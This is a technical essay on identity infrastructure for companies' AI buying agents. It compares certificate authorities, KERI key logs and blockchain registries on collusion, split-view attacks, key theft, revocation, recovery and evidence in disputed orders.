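A shared order of transactions is most useful when two people want something that only one can have. If an owner sells an agent's token to one buyer and then tries to sell it again, the order on the blockchain determines who owns it. A smart contract can also exchange the token for the payment in a single transaction, so neither side can take both. A KERI log could record a change of control too, but the buyer would have to rely on witnesses the seller had chosen, and the payment would happen outside the log.

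Names raise the same issue, because if two companies want the same short name for their agents, someone has to decide who asked first. KERI has no short names, and ANS leaves the decision to the domain name system.

Money is perhaps the clearest case. A smart contract that holds the joint budget of A's forty buying agents can check how much is left before every payment. A database run by A could do this more cheaply, but the contract is better if B also wants assurance that the money exists and that A cannot quietly take it back.

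Key changes don't compete with one another in this way, so Smith argues that KERI needs only the order of events within each log. On a blockchain, every validator has to process A's key change along with everyone else's transactions, and A pays to have it ordered relative to strangers' payments, though nobody needs to know that order. An agent that exists for ten minutes would be gone before its registration became final. Registering 1,000 such agents a day would cost A nearly 900 dollars daily at AgentDID's estimated price, whereas a single event in A's KERI log can approve many agents at once.

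The best reply is that when B looks up a did:ethr identifier and sees no newer key, it can conclude that A has not registered one, provided its copy of the blockchain is current. With a KERI log, B can draw that conclusion only if it has good watchers. For companies that deal with many strangers, having a known place to look may well be worth a dollar per identifier. Regular trading partners gain little from it because they can exchange their logs directly.

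The blockchain's advantage also depends on everyone using the same blockchain. Ethereum's *ERC 8004* provides for one registry on each blockchain and lets an agent register on several. A could therefore give its agent one key on Ethereum and another on Base, and the two entries would have no shared order. The purchasing contract should state the full identifier, including the blockchain and the registry.

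A can also combine the methods by registering only its main identifier on a blockchain and using that identifier's key to sign credentials for its forty agents. A then pays only when the main key changes, and B can still look up the newest main key without finding a watcher.

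## What colluding parties can get away with

In all three systems, supplier B relies on parties who may be dishonest. The table gives the smallest group that could make B accept a false key for Company A, or could show B and an auditor different histories. An intruder who has taken over a party's systems counts as that party.

The KERI and blockchain rows apply only if B already knows A's identifier. If B doesn't, one dishonest credential issuer can vouch for an impostor's identifier, just as one CA can certify an impostor's key.

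| System | Who can pass off a false key as A's | Who can show two parties different histories | Who could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public CA, and B insists on logged certificates | One CA that B trusts | The CA and two log operators | A's monitor, if the logs publish the certificate; otherwise anyone who looks for it there and finds it missing |
| Any CA, and B does not insist on logging | One CA that B trusts | The same CA | Someone who happens to see both certificates |
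| KERI, five separate witness operators, four of whom must sign | A thief with A's next keys | A and three witnesses | Anyone who obtains both versions |
| KERI, A owns all the witnesses | A thief with A's next keys | A alone | Anyone who obtains both versions |
| did:ethr on Ethereum | A thief with A's controlling key | Validators with a third of the stake, if the rest are split; or B's gateway alone | Anyone who checks the blockchain independently |
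| ERC-8004 registry with replaceable rules | The registry's owner | The same parties as for did:ethr | Anyone who watches for changes to the rules |

### One certificate authority is enough

B's software accepts a certificate from any CA in its trust store, so a careful CA on A's side doesn't protect B. Even an honest CA can be tricked into issuing a false certificate. Smith describes attacks in which the attacker tampers with DNS or reroutes internet traffic, so that the CA's check of a domain reaches the attacker's server instead of the owner's.

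The best-known case is DigiNotar, a Dutch CA that also issued certificates for the Dutch government. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins et al., 2012) reconstructs the break-in. An intruder entered DigiNotar's web servers on June 17, 2011, reached the CA servers on July 1 and issued the first false certificate on July 10. DigiNotar noticed on July 19, revoked the false certificates it knew of, and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the intrusion.

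It had missed a certificate for Google's domains. Attackers used this certificate for weeks to impersonate Google, mostly to people in Iran, until someone posted it publicly on August 28, seven weeks after the first false certificate was issued. The attack reached 298,140 internet addresses, a rough guide to the number of victims. Chrome had warned a user in Iran because Google had built the expected keys for its own sites into the browser, but B's software has no such list for A.

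The investigators found 531 false certificates, but there may have been more, because DigiNotar kept its logs on the servers that the intruder broke into, and he had tampered with them. He could also have issued copies of real certificates that differed only in the key. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected systems. In a dispute, this would hurt B even if its certificate for A were genuine, since A could claim that the intruder had made it.

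The DigiNotar break-in prompted the development of Certificate Transparency, which exposes false certificates only if someone checks its public logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian CA Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a DNS service run by Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Fina said its staff had entered the wrong address during internal tests. Fina had put the certificates in the logs, but the first public report appeared on the forum Hacker News on September 1, 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate was issued.

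On September 3, Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, gave details of three certificates that were still valid. Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina, began blocking the certificates that evening, and Fina revoked the last of them the next morning. Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple's software had never trusted Fina by default. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates. Fina said it had destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare could not verify this.

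Cloudflare runs a log and a monitoring service for its customers, yet it missed all twelve certificates. Its monitor didn't raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses, and its staff had left alerts off for some of its own domains because there were too many alerts to review. They also misjudged two private reports before they saw Zhang's. Company A would probably have fewer alerts, but someone would still need to read them.

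Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky because Fina could have left these certificates out of the logs, and most DNS software would still have accepted them. B's ordering server probably accepts unlogged certificates too. Feisty Duck's *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication* points out that mandatory logging comes from the web's rules, and that CAs can generally issue unlogged certificates for other uses, such as mail servers.

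Careful checks on a company don't help if someone steals the resulting certificate. On April 2, 2026, an attacker sent malware disguised as a screenshot to support staff at DigiCert, one of the largest CAs. Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* reports that the attacker found codes for orders DigiCert had already approved and used them to collect, in customers' names, extended validation certificates for signing software. DigiCert found one infected computer within a day but, according to SecurityWeek, did not find the second until April 14. It revoked 60 certificates and tied 27 of them to the attacker. Outsiders had reported 11 of those 27 after linking them to malware.

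### How a log operator can hide a certificate

Suppose a CA certifies an impostor's key for company-a.example and wants to hide this from A. It needs the log operators' help. The simplest method is for the operators to sign the timestamps but never add the certificate to the logs. When Chrome's *Opt-in SCT Auditing* was written, Chrome checked the signature on a timestamp but not whether the certificate was in the log.

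If B asks for proof that the certificate is in the log, a colluding operator needs a split view, which is two versions of the same log. Entry 5,000 is the impostor's certificate in one version and a harmless certificate in the other. The operator signs both root hashes, then gives B the first version and A's monitor the second. Each proof is valid for its own version, so neither B nor the monitor notices anything wrong. The versions can never merge, because all later root hashes differ. The operator therefore has to keep B and A from comparing root hashes for as long as the deception lasts. Anyone who obtains both signed root hashes for the same number of entries can prove that the operator cheated.

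Chrome requires timestamps from two logs, or three if the certificate lasts more than 180 days, and at least two companies must operate the logs. It therefore takes two dishonest operators to cheat. According to Hardenize's *Chrome Removes One Google Log Requirement from CT Policy*, one of the logs had to be Google's until April 2022, when Google dropped the rule and relied on auditing instead.

Chrome now sends Google the certificates and timestamps from a small share of connections, and Google checks whether the certificates are in the logs. The check covers only users who have switched on enhanced protection and excludes certificates from private CAs, as a member of the Chrome team explains in *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?* (2023). Auditing works well against mass attacks. If Google checked one connection in 10,000, it would almost certainly detect an attack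 on 300,000 connections, but it would miss a certificate used once, to deceive B, 99.99 percent of the time.

Google also tests the logs directly. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes near real-time checks that logs include certificates and remain consistent, and a goal of responding to incidents within 24 hours. Google can stop accepting a log that fails. But a copy of Chrome stops requiring timestamps if it has gone 70 days without an update or a new list of approved logs, so an attacker who can block updates for that long can turn off the requirement.

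Someone who checks only one version of a log cannot tell that another exists. *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018) proposed ways for browsers, websites and auditors to exchange what they had seen, but the draft expired. In a newer IETF draft, *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), each CA keeps its own log, and other servers, called cosigners, sign the log's current state. Each cosigner follows only one version. The relying party's software determines which cosigners count, whereas in KERI an agent's operator picks the witnesses. If the relying party's software accepts any one of three cosigners, a dishonest CA could still give each a different version, so the draft advises monitors to compare all three cosigners' versions.

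### When the operator owns the witnesses

KERI does not prevent Company A from running all five of its witnesses itself. GLEIF's *vLEI EGF v4.0 Trust Assurance Framework* (2026) even requires GLEIF to set up and maintain its own witness pool.

Suppose A wants its auditor to believe that the 40,000-euro order was a forgery. A writes two versions of event 7, both dated before the order. Version X keeps the agent's key in force, and version Y replaces it. All five witnesses sign both. B receives X and ships the goods. The auditor receives Y, concludes that the order was signed with a retired key, and approves accounts that leave out the debt. Both versions have five receipts, so a higher threshold wouldn't have helped. The overlap rule assumes that only a few witnesses are dishonest, but here all five belong to A.

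Trust over IP acknowledges that the witness procedure may not protect a relying party in this case, and that protection must come from "some other process under the validator's control". It says the procedure is mainly meant to protect the controller's ability to publish its history. A's own witnesses do this well because they keep the log available if one server fails, but they don't protect B from A. Infominer's notes in *Security Considerations of KERI*, from a session that Smith led, likewise say that witnesses secure only the availability of the log, and that relying parties depend on detecting conflicting versions.

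B therefore depends on its watchers exchanging copies of the log with the auditor's watchers. Three watchers that only fetch the log from A's witnesses will all receive version X and agree with each other, and thirty probably would too, because A can send Y to the auditor and X to everyone else. GLEIF recommends watchers to relying parties but doesn't require them, and companies that offer watchers as a service declare their own compliance with GLEIF's rules.

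If the dispute reaches an arbitrator, B can produce X and the auditor can produce Y, and A's signatures on both will expose the deception. A may then blame a thief, which is hard to believe if its five witnesses had separate logins, but easier to believe if one password opened them all.

B can prepare for this by placing a hash of A's event 7 in its own log when it accepts the order. Trust over IP notes that even someone who had captured all of A's keys and witnesses couldn't forge B's signature on that entry. The entry helps show which version existed first, provided others have kept copies of B's log too.

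### Cutting a relying party off

An attacker who cannot corrupt B's watchers can try an eclipse attack, which cuts B off from them. *Witnessing Sigstore's transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* describes this problem for Sigstore, which keeps a public log of software signatures. To detect a conflicting version of the log, a user has to reach at least one honest witness that has seen it. Whoever controls the user's network can block every honest witness and leave only a dishonest one reachable.

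Trust over IP replies that a large and diverse set of observers makes isolation infeasible in practice. According to the notes from Smith's session, KERI would resist isolation about as well as Bitcoin if it had a comparable network, with thousands of watchers. GLEIF recommends a pool of three watchers. Even thousands would not help if the attacker controlled a router that carried all of B's traffic.

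B can turn most such attacks into delays by refusing large orders whenever its watchers don't answer, since the attacker can block a watcher's answers but can't forge its signature. B should also send a random number with each query and require the watcher to sign it, so that the attacker can't replay an old answer. B may then lose a sale during an outage, but it won't accept a false history just because it couldn't reach its watchers. This doesn't help if the watchers have seen only one version.

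New relying parties are the easiest to deceive, because they have no earlier copy of the log to compare. A thief who obtains keys that A retired years ago, and who controls enough of the witnesses from that time, can write an alternative history from that point onward. Anyone who kept the original log can expose him, so he has to find a victim who has never seen it and prevent that victim from asking others.

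### When the identifier is worth nothing

According to Trust over IP, an identifier "loses all its value" to anyone who detects equivocation, and this threat should keep controllers honest. But the threat deters A only if *pV* > *G*, where *p* is the probability that someone finds out, *V* is what the identifier is still worth to A, and *G* is what A gains by cheating. If A gains 40,000 euros and has an 80 percent chance of getting caught, the identifier must be worth more than 50,000 euros. A buying agent's identifier is worth almost nothing if it took a fraction of a second to create and A plans to abandon it after one order.

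The argument works better if A has delegated the identifier from its main one. An agent that exists for ten minutes and never changes its key has only one event in its log, so there is nothing in it to equivocate about. A could still show B a main log that approves the agent and show the auditor one that doesn't, but this would put the main identifier at risk. A longer-lived agent also needs approval in the main log for every key change, but not for interaction events. It could therefore sign one version that anchors an order and another that doesn't, and only its own identifier would be at risk.

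B should therefore accept disposable agents only under a main identifier that A would be sorry to lose, and count any agent's equivocation against that identifier. KERI leaves this choice to B. A can replace even the main identifier by creating another and applying for a new vLEI, but it cannot easily replace its registered company, its assets and its contract with B. A contract clause that makes A bear the loss if anyone produces two conflicting signed histories would probably deter A more than the risk of losing an identifier.

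Such a clause needs an exception for stolen keys. Smith's session listed equivocation forced by an outsider among the harms a controller can suffer. If B permanently rejected A after any conflict, a competitor who stole an agent's key could ruin A's standing by signing two versions of one event.

### The cheapest party to corrupt on a blockchain

Ethereum's validators have deposited more than 30 million ether. To finalize two conflicting histories, validators holding at least a third of this would have to sign both. They would lose those deposits, worth at least 10 billion dollars even at 1,000 dollars per ether, and still couldn't forge A's signature. That wouldn't be worth it for 40,000 euros' worth of goods, although the attack would be cheaper on BNB Smart Chain, which has far fewer validators.

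The owner of a registry with replaceable rules is a much better target, because anyone who steals or buys the owner's key can assign a new key to A's agent. If several people have to approve a change, the attacker has to corrupt several of them, but still doesn't need billions of dollars. Unlike a dishonest validator, the owner has no deposit to lose.

Corrupting a credential issuer leaves even less trace. The impostor creates his own identifier, gets one employee of the issuer to sign a credential linking it to Company A, and shows the credential only to B. The registry contains a valid entry for the impostor's key, and no validator has done anything wrong. A may never find out. The DigiCert attacker used a support chat and a disguised file to obtain certificates in real companies' names, and the same trick could work on a credential issuer.

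Using a dishonest gateway takes even fewer resources. B can protect itself by checking the gateway's answers, but it cannot easily check whether an issuer's employee was honest.

### Remedies and the authority they bring back

To guard against operator-owned witnesses, B could demand that A use witnesses from a list kept by an industry association. A would then need accomplices among companies it doesn't control. But the association could drop a witness for political or commercial reasons, or come under government pressure. A would also lose some of its freedom to change witnesses, which KERI's designers consider one of the system's advantages.

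The web is moving toward a similar arrangement. In a test programme for Merkle Tree Certificates, Chrome requires signatures from cosigners that keep full copies of the CA's log. This protects users even if they know nothing about cosigners, but it gives Google a say over which CAs can operate.

Rules on where witnesses may run need less authority, because A can still choose any operator that complies. But to stop A from running every witness itself on rented servers, the rules would also have to limit common ownership. Someone would then have to decide whether two subsidiaries of one group count as separate, and check who owns each operator, because a dishonest operator would falsely declare that it complies.

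The best remedy for B is probably for the whole industry to share watchers. GLEIF's *vLEI Q&A* (2023) proposes "Super Watchers" that monitor every relevant identifier in an ecosystem. If B and the auditor use the same one, A can no longer show them different versions unnoticed. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* describes a related approach for public logs, in which independent witnesses exchange what they see so that all users get the same history.

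A shared watcher has less power than a CA. It cannot forge A's signature, so the worst it can do is hide a conflicting version or refuse to answer. B can guard against this by using a second watcher under different ownership. However, the operator of a shared watcher learns which companies check on each other, which could reveal a planned deal. It might also sell its service only to large companies. An industry that relied on a single watcher would again have to trust one organization to report conflicts.

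Mandatory logging would help most where B now accepts certificates that nobody else can see. DigiCert stopped letting customers keep new public website certificates out of the logs on June 1, 2026. For agents, B and other suppliers could agree to reject any key or company credential missing from a public log. A could then search the log for credentials it never requested, including a false one from a corrupt issuer.

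Someone has to decide which logs to accept and what to do about a log that breaks the rules. Browser makers do this for websites, and few CAs can ignore them. Suppliers have no comparable body, and if only B applied a rule, the main effect would be that B lost customers. Logging would also make public how many agents A runs and, if the agents' names include a department or role, what A uses them for. A could put random numbers in the names instead, but B would then learn less from them.

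## Revoking keys and recovering from theft

In case 1 of the disputed order, company A, supplier B and the parties they rely on are all honest, but B still receives a forged order for 40,000 euros. A thief copies the agent's key at 14:00 and signs the order with it at 14:20, and company A notices at 15:10. At 15:15, A asks its certificate authority (CA) to revoke the agent's certificate, adds a rotation to its KERI log, or sends a key change to Ethereum, depending on the system it uses. The table shows what B would find if it checked the stolen key at three different times.

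| System | 14:20 | Just after 15:15 | 15:15 the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public CA, ordinary certificate | Valid | Valid until the CA acts | Revoked, but B's list may not show it for another day |
| Public CA, six-day certificate | Valid | Valid | Valid unless it has expired by then |
| Private CA, one-hour certificate | Valid | Expired | Expired |
| KERI | Valid | Retired, once witnesses have signed the rotation and B's watchers have fetched it | Retired |
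| did:ethr on Ethereum | Valid | Replaced, once a block contains the change | Replaced |

B accepts the order at 14:20 in every row, because only the thief knows about the theft at that point. None of the systems warns B at 15:15, so B finds out when its software next checks the key, which may be when the next order arrives. A should therefore phone B at 15:10, and the purchasing contract should specify whom to call.

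The one-hour certificate expires before A notices the theft. SPIRE creates a new key pair for each certificate, so a key the thief copied at 14:00 is useless by 15:00. However, a thief who controls the agent's machine can also use the next key.

### Revocation lists and online checks

A CA announces revocations in a certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed file with the serial numbers of certificates the CA has withdrawn before they expire. B's software downloads the file and looks for the serial number of A's certificate.

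The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* give a public CA 24 hours to revoke a certificate after the customer requests it or the CA obtains evidence that someone stole the private key. The CA then has another 24 hours to publish a list that includes the revocation. If A reports the theft at 15:15 on Monday, the list may not change until 15:15 on Wednesday, and B's software may keep using an older copy for longer. The rules apply only to server certificates, so a private CA that certifies A's agents sets its own deadlines. The rules also don't require B to check anything, although a note says relying parties should.

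CAs later added a faster method, the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). B's software asks the CA's server about one certificate and gets a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". If no answer arrives and B's software rejects the certificate, an outage at the CA stops B from trading with any of that CA's customers. If the software accepts the certificate anyway, a thief who can block the query can keep using the stolen key.

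Most software accepts a certificate when an OCSP check gets no answer, according to *Intent to End OCSP Service* by Let's Encrypt, the nonprofit CA that issues the most certificates. Website owners could have asked browsers to require a fresh answer, but the security researcher Helme writes that this was unpopular because it made a site's availability depend on a server its owner didn't control. Feisty Duck concludes that browsers either skipped OCSP or used it in a way that made nobody safer.

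OCSP also harms privacy, because the CA learns who is checking which certificate and could work out whom B trades with and when. Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP service on August 6, 2025, mainly for this reason (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*). The service had handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak that year. Let's Encrypt now publishes only revocation lists, which B can download without revealing which certificate it wants to check. Google's CA delayed its own OCSP shutdown to May 1, 2026 after users who still depended on the service asked for more time (Google Trust Services, 2025, *October 2025*).

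B can be stricter than a browser. Someone who wants to read a web page won't wait an hour for a revocation list, but an order for 40,000 euros can usually wait. When B's software has no recent list, it can refuse large orders and still accept small ones.

### Certificates that expire sooner

Since revocation works badly, the web's main remedy is to make certificates expire sooner. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) set the schedule below. 25 CAs voted in favour, as did Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. Five CAs abstained and none voted against.

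| Date of issue | Longest lifetime | Average time left at a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| From March 15, 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| From March 15, 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| From March 15, 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days |

The last column shows how long the thief can use the key against a supplier that never checks for revocation. It assumes that the theft happens at a random time and that A replaces each certificate just as it expires.

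The CA/Browser Forum explained the change by noting that a certificate describes the facts on the day it is issued and becomes less accurate over time. Revocation also requires several parties to act in time, whereas B's software needs only a clock to reject an expired certificate.

Let's Encrypt goes further and now offers certificates that last 160 hours, a little over six days (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). Customers have to ask for them. The default lifetime is still 90 days and will fall to 45 over the next few years. The six-day certificates don't contain the address of a revocation list or an OCSP server (Let's Encrypt, 2025), and the Forum's rules don't require CAs to revoke certificates this short-lived. B therefore has no way to check whether the certificate has been revoked, but it expires within 160 hours, after which the thief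 can no longer use it.

A short lifetime helps only if each new certificate has a new key. If A's software keeps renewing the certificate for the same key, the thief's copy keeps working.

Short lifetimes also leave less evidence. If a certificate expires without being revoked, no public list shows that A reported a theft, so six months later an arbitrator has only A's and B's accounts of what happened. CAs usually drop even ordinary revoked certificates from the list some time after they expire. The Forum requires CAs to keep their own records for at least two years. B should save the certificate chain and the latest revocation list with every large order.

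To recover from a theft, A generates a new key pair, proves to a CA that it controls company-a.example, and gets a new certificate for the same name. This works even if the thief took every key A had, because A's right to the name depends on controlling the domain. The weak point is A's account with its domain registrar, because a thief who takes it over can obtain certificates for the name.

### Removing a thief's events from a key log

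In KERI, a thief who has only the agent's current keys can sign orders, and can add interaction events to the log if the witnesses accept them, but he can't sign the next rotation. A recovers by rotating to the next keys. Trust over IP also lets this rotation displace false events already in the log.

Suppose the agent's log has a rotation at position 7, a genuine interaction event at 8, a false one at 9 and a genuine one at 10. A signs a new rotation for position 9. B's software accepts it even though position 9 already has an event. It moves the old events 9 and 10 to a disputed branch and continues the log from the new rotation. Event 10 was genuine, so A has to add its content again.

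Three rules apply at any one position in the log:

- A rotation can displace an interaction event, unless another rotation already comes after that event.
- An interaction event cannot displace anything.
- A rotation cannot displace another rotation, unless the identifier is a delegated one.

If A sees the theft and immediately adds a rotation at position 11, the thief can no longer sign new events, but under the first rule false event 9 becomes permanent because a rotation follows it. A should first get the full log from its witnesses, find the earliest false event and place the rotation there. This takes only seconds if A's software is ready for it. A can also run watchers on its own log to alert it to events it never signed.

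People who fetch the log after the recovery see only the repaired version. Those who stored the false events earlier keep them, marked as disputed.

The repair doesn't affect the 40,000-euro order if the thief only signed it and sent it to B. The order was never in the log, and its signature still matches the key that was in force from position 7.

GLEIF sets a procedure for this kind of recovery for the firms that issue vLEIs. An issuer whose keys are stolen must report the recovery within 24 hours of learning of the theft, write a rotation that displaces the false events, and have GLEIF confirm it in GLEIF's own log. It must also investigate the theft and send GLEIF an explanation for a public registry. GLEIF can require it to replace all affected credentials. The issuer pays for the investigation and any replacements. Company A has no such duties for its agents unless a contract imposes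 them.

### Stolen next keys and stolen old keys

A thief who has the next keys of A's main identifier can rotate to his own keys and replace the witnesses in the same event. If A tries to rotate afterwards, everyone who has seen the thief's rotation will reject A's as conflicting. A then has to abandon the identifier, as GLEIF's rules state. A needs a new identifier, a new vLEI, new identifiers for its forty agents and an amendment to its contract with B.

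If A discovers the theft before the thief uses the keys, A can still save the identifier by rotating first, which commits to new next keys that the thief doesn't have. Losing the next keys, for instance in a fire, is less urgent but still serious, because A can then never change its keys again.

Trust over IP acknowledges that recovery is easier in systems run by an administrator, who can assign new keys to the rightful owner. A CA does much the same when it issues A a new certificate. In KERI, nobody has this power over a main identifier, so no administrator can take the identifier from A or return it if A loses control of it.

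Old keys carry a different risk, because someone may later steal the private keys from a backup or use a better algorithm to compute them from the public keys, which stay in the log. A thief with retired signing keys can write a different interaction event for an old position, but he also needs receipts from enough of the witnesses A had at the time. If he has the keys that signed an old rotation, he can write a different version of that rotation and name his own witnesses, so he doesn't need receipts from A's.

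Only earlier copies of the log protect against this, so A can ask B to sign a receipt for each key rotation. If B later loses its copy and accepts a false history, A can show B the receipts B signed for the real history.

In the simplest setup, the keys that sign a rotation then go into daily use. A thief who copies the current keys of A's main identifier can therefore write a false version of its latest rotation and deceive a newcomer who has no other copy. Trust over IP recommends keeping separate keys for rotations and using each only once. Even without separate rotation keys, agents with delegated identifiers have some protection, because a false rotation also needs A's approval.

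### How a delegator can rescue an agent's identifier

Suppose a thief has the current and next keys of one of A's forty agents, and A's software automatically approves every rotation an agent requests. The thief signs a rotation for position 5 in the agent's log and commits to next keys of his own. A's software approves the rotation in event 40 of A's main log.

A still has the keys that the thief used, because he only copied them. It signs a different rotation for position 5 and approves it in event 41 of its main log. Relying parties switch to A's version because its approval came later. The specification covers two other situations:

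- If the main log approves both versions in the same event, the one that comes later in the event's list wins.
- If the approval of the false version is in an interaction event, A can displace that event with a rotation at the same position in the main log and approve the correct version there. This helps if the thief also had the current keys of A's main identifier.

If A's identifier also has a delegator, the same rules apply one level up, and so on to the top. If the replacement satisfies no rule at any level, B's software discards it.

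A must turn off automatic approval before starting the repair. The thief still has the keys for position 5, so he could sign a third version, which would replace the repair if it were approved later. After the repair, A should immediately add a rotation at position 6. Only the latest rotation in a delegated log can be replaced, so this makes the repair at position 5 permanent.

The same restriction works against A if the thief acts first. Once A's main log contains an approval of the thief's rotation at position 6, A can't replace the thief's earlier rotation at position 5. A can't replace the rotation at position 6 either, because that requires the next keys, which the thief chose at position 5. The agent's identifier is then lost, and A has to create a new one.

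A therefore has until the second approval to notice the theft, and it can lengthen that time by approving rotations slowly. GLEIF requires a separate login, outside the usual channel, to approve an issuer's rotation. An issuer that wants to rotate again within six months must first contact GLEIF's representatives, so a thief would have to talk to a person to get a second rotation approved that soon.

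According to GLEIF's rules, a delegator can also remedy the loss of an agent's next keys. But the specification requires those keys to sign the agent's next rotation, so A should keep a backup of them.

### Revoking a credential

If a thief copies the key of a short-lived agent that has no next keys, A cannot retire that key in the agent's log. A can instead give the agent a credential that expires after ten minutes, or one that A can revoke. B must then check both the key and the credential.

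Issuers of vLEIs record the credentials they issue and revoke in a registry that witnesses help publish. B looks up A's credential there before accepting an order. GLEIF also requires issuers to monitor for false revocations, which could cut an honest company off from its suppliers. It recommends that issuers offer a way to challenge an entry.

Issuers of other verifiable credentials often publish a long string of bits, one for each credential, and change a credential's bit from 0 to 1 to revoke it. B downloads the whole string, so the issuer doesn't learn which credential B is checking. As with a revocation list, B has to decide how old a copy it will accept.

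Company A's vLEI stays valid when A rotates a stolen key. If A has to abandon the identifier, the issuer must revoke the vLEI, because otherwise a valid credential still links A to an identifier the thief controls.

### Key changes and guardians on a blockchain

With did:ethr, if a thief copies only the agent's signing key, A revokes it in the registry contract and adds a new one. The blockchain permanently records the block in which this happened, so an arbitrator can later see that A revoked the key at about 15:15.

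If someone steals the controlling key, both A and the thief can send a transaction that names a new one, and whoever's transaction enters a block first controls the entry. The thief usually has a head start because he knows about the theft before A does. If A loses the controlling key and has no backup, nobody can change the entry. A then can't revoke its signing keys, although those with an expiry date stop working on that date.

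A can prepare for the loss or theft of its controlling key by making a smart contract the controller and appointing guardians. For example, the guardians could be A's bank, its law firm and three directors, and the contract could let any three of the five replace the key. The guardians can't sign orders for the agent, and A doesn't need them for ordinary changes.

Guardians could also conspire to take the identifier from A, so such contracts often delay a replacement by a day or two to give A time to object. If the current controlling key alone can cancel the replacement, a thief who has it can block every rescue, but if it can't, A can't stop three dishonest guardians on its own. A reasonable compromise is to let the controlling key and one guardian cancel together. The contract should also delay changes made with the controlling key, or a thief can remove the guardians before they act.

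In the ERC-8004 registry, a thief who has the owner's key can transfer the agent's token to himself and then register his own signing wallet. A can reduce this risk by letting a contract with guardians own the token. If the registry's rules can be replaced, the registry's owner could also return the token to A, but that power makes that owner an attractive target.

### Orders signed before the withdrawal

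In all three systems, the signature on the forged order remains valid after A revokes the key, because the key was in force at 14:20. By revoking the key, A tells B to stop accepting it, but this doesn't determine who pays for the orders B has already accepted.

The contract between A and B can settle who bears the loss. It could make A liable for all orders that arrive before A reports the theft, since only A can protect the key. Or it could cap A's liability, which would give B a reason to question an unusually large order. Without such a clause, a court would have to decide whether each company had been careful enough.

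A waiting period would have prevented the loss in this example. If B held large orders for an hour and then checked the key again, it would recheck A's key at 15:20, five minutes after A withdrew it. With KERI or Ethereum, B would probably see the withdrawal in time. With a public CA, the revocation list would probably still be out of date, so B would need A's phone call to learn of the withdrawal.

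The waiting period delays every large order by an hour, even for honest companies. It also lets A cancel any of these orders during that hour by reporting a theft.

### Backdated orders

The thief signs the second order at 16:00 but dates it 13:50. If B's software compares that date with the time A withdrew the key, it will accept the order. The software should instead use the order's arrival time and reject anything signed with a key that A has already withdrawn.

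This protects B against the thief but doesn't help A against a dishonest B. B could buy the stolen key, create an order dated 13:50 and claim it arrived at 13:51. The only evidence of the arrival time would come from B's own server.

An independent timestamp solves this. When a real order arrives, B sends its hash to a timestamping service, which adds the current time, signs the result and returns it. The service never receives the order itself. The contract can then state that A is bound only by orders with an independent timestamp from before the withdrawal. Anchoring the order's hash in a log that B doesn't control can serve the same purpose. B also needs evidence of when A withdrew the key. It can get this from the blockchain, from the CA's saved list or, because a KERI log alone shows only the sequence of events, from watchers that recorded when they first saw the rotation.

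The dates in a certificate are weaker evidence than they look, because the CA can backdate them. The CA/Browser Forum (2019) wrote that some of its past and present members had done this several times to get around rules that applied from a certain date. A signed timestamp from a Certificate Transparency log is better evidence of when a certificate existed, because it comes from someone other than the CA.

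Timestamps don't expose the forged order from 14:20. It really did arrive before the withdrawal, so its timestamp is correct.

### False claims of theft

In case 2, where A reports a theft that never happened, every record can be the same as in case 1. A public CA doesn't have to find out whether a theft took place, since it must revoke a certificate within 24 hours if the customer asks without giving a reason. A could even fake evidence of the theft. Someone who finds a stolen key can prove they have it by signing a message with it, and A can produce the same signature because it also has the key.

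KERI's recovery rules also let a dishonest A hide an order from anyone who fetches the agent's log later. If A anchored the order at position 9 of the log, A can add a rotation at the same position, which moves the order to the disputed branch. B can still prove that A's key signed the order, provided B kept the old event 9 and its receipts.

According to Trust over IP, "any key compromise is still the responsibility of the controller", who may be held accountable for the harm it causes. The specification makes no exception for an honest victim. The rule is sensible because if A has to pay whether or not a thief signed the order, A gains nothing by falsely reporting a theft. It also gives A a reason to protect its keys well. But a technical specification can't bind a court, so the contract should repeat the rule.

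The rule is harsh for a company that took every reasonable precaution, and A may refuse to sign a contract that makes it liable without limit. If the contract excuses A in cases of proven theft, B will have to look for evidence outside the three systems. B can start with the delivery address. A thief gains little from goods that arrive at A's own warehouse, and if A kept them, its claim of theft is hard to believe. Login records from witnesses that A doesn't own may show where the signer connected from. Several reports of theft within a year, each after a fall in prices, would also count against A.

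### Evidence that outlives its algorithm

A thief who can compute a private key from its public key can steal it without breaking into anything. In RSA, an older signature method that is still common, he can do this by finding the two prime factors of a large number in the public key. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to factor 1024-bit RSA keys and forge signatures for them with fewer resources, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*.

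This hardly affects new certificates from public CAs, which have to reject RSA keys shorter than 2048 bits, but it matters for old records and private systems. Some mail servers, for example, still sign messages with 1024-bit keys, so an email in which A confirms an order may now be weaker evidence than B assumes.

On November 9, Kovacs described keys of 2048 bits or more as secure. Three weeks later, according to Tangermann's *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (2026), Germany's Federal Office for Information Security was reviewing claims that someone had broken 2048-bit RSA. On December 5, the Associated Press' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses* (2026) reported that unreleased models from the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems behind online encryption. Physics World reports that new results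 from Google Quantum AI and the start-up Oratomic could mean quantum computers threaten RSA and elliptic-curve keys sooner than expected.

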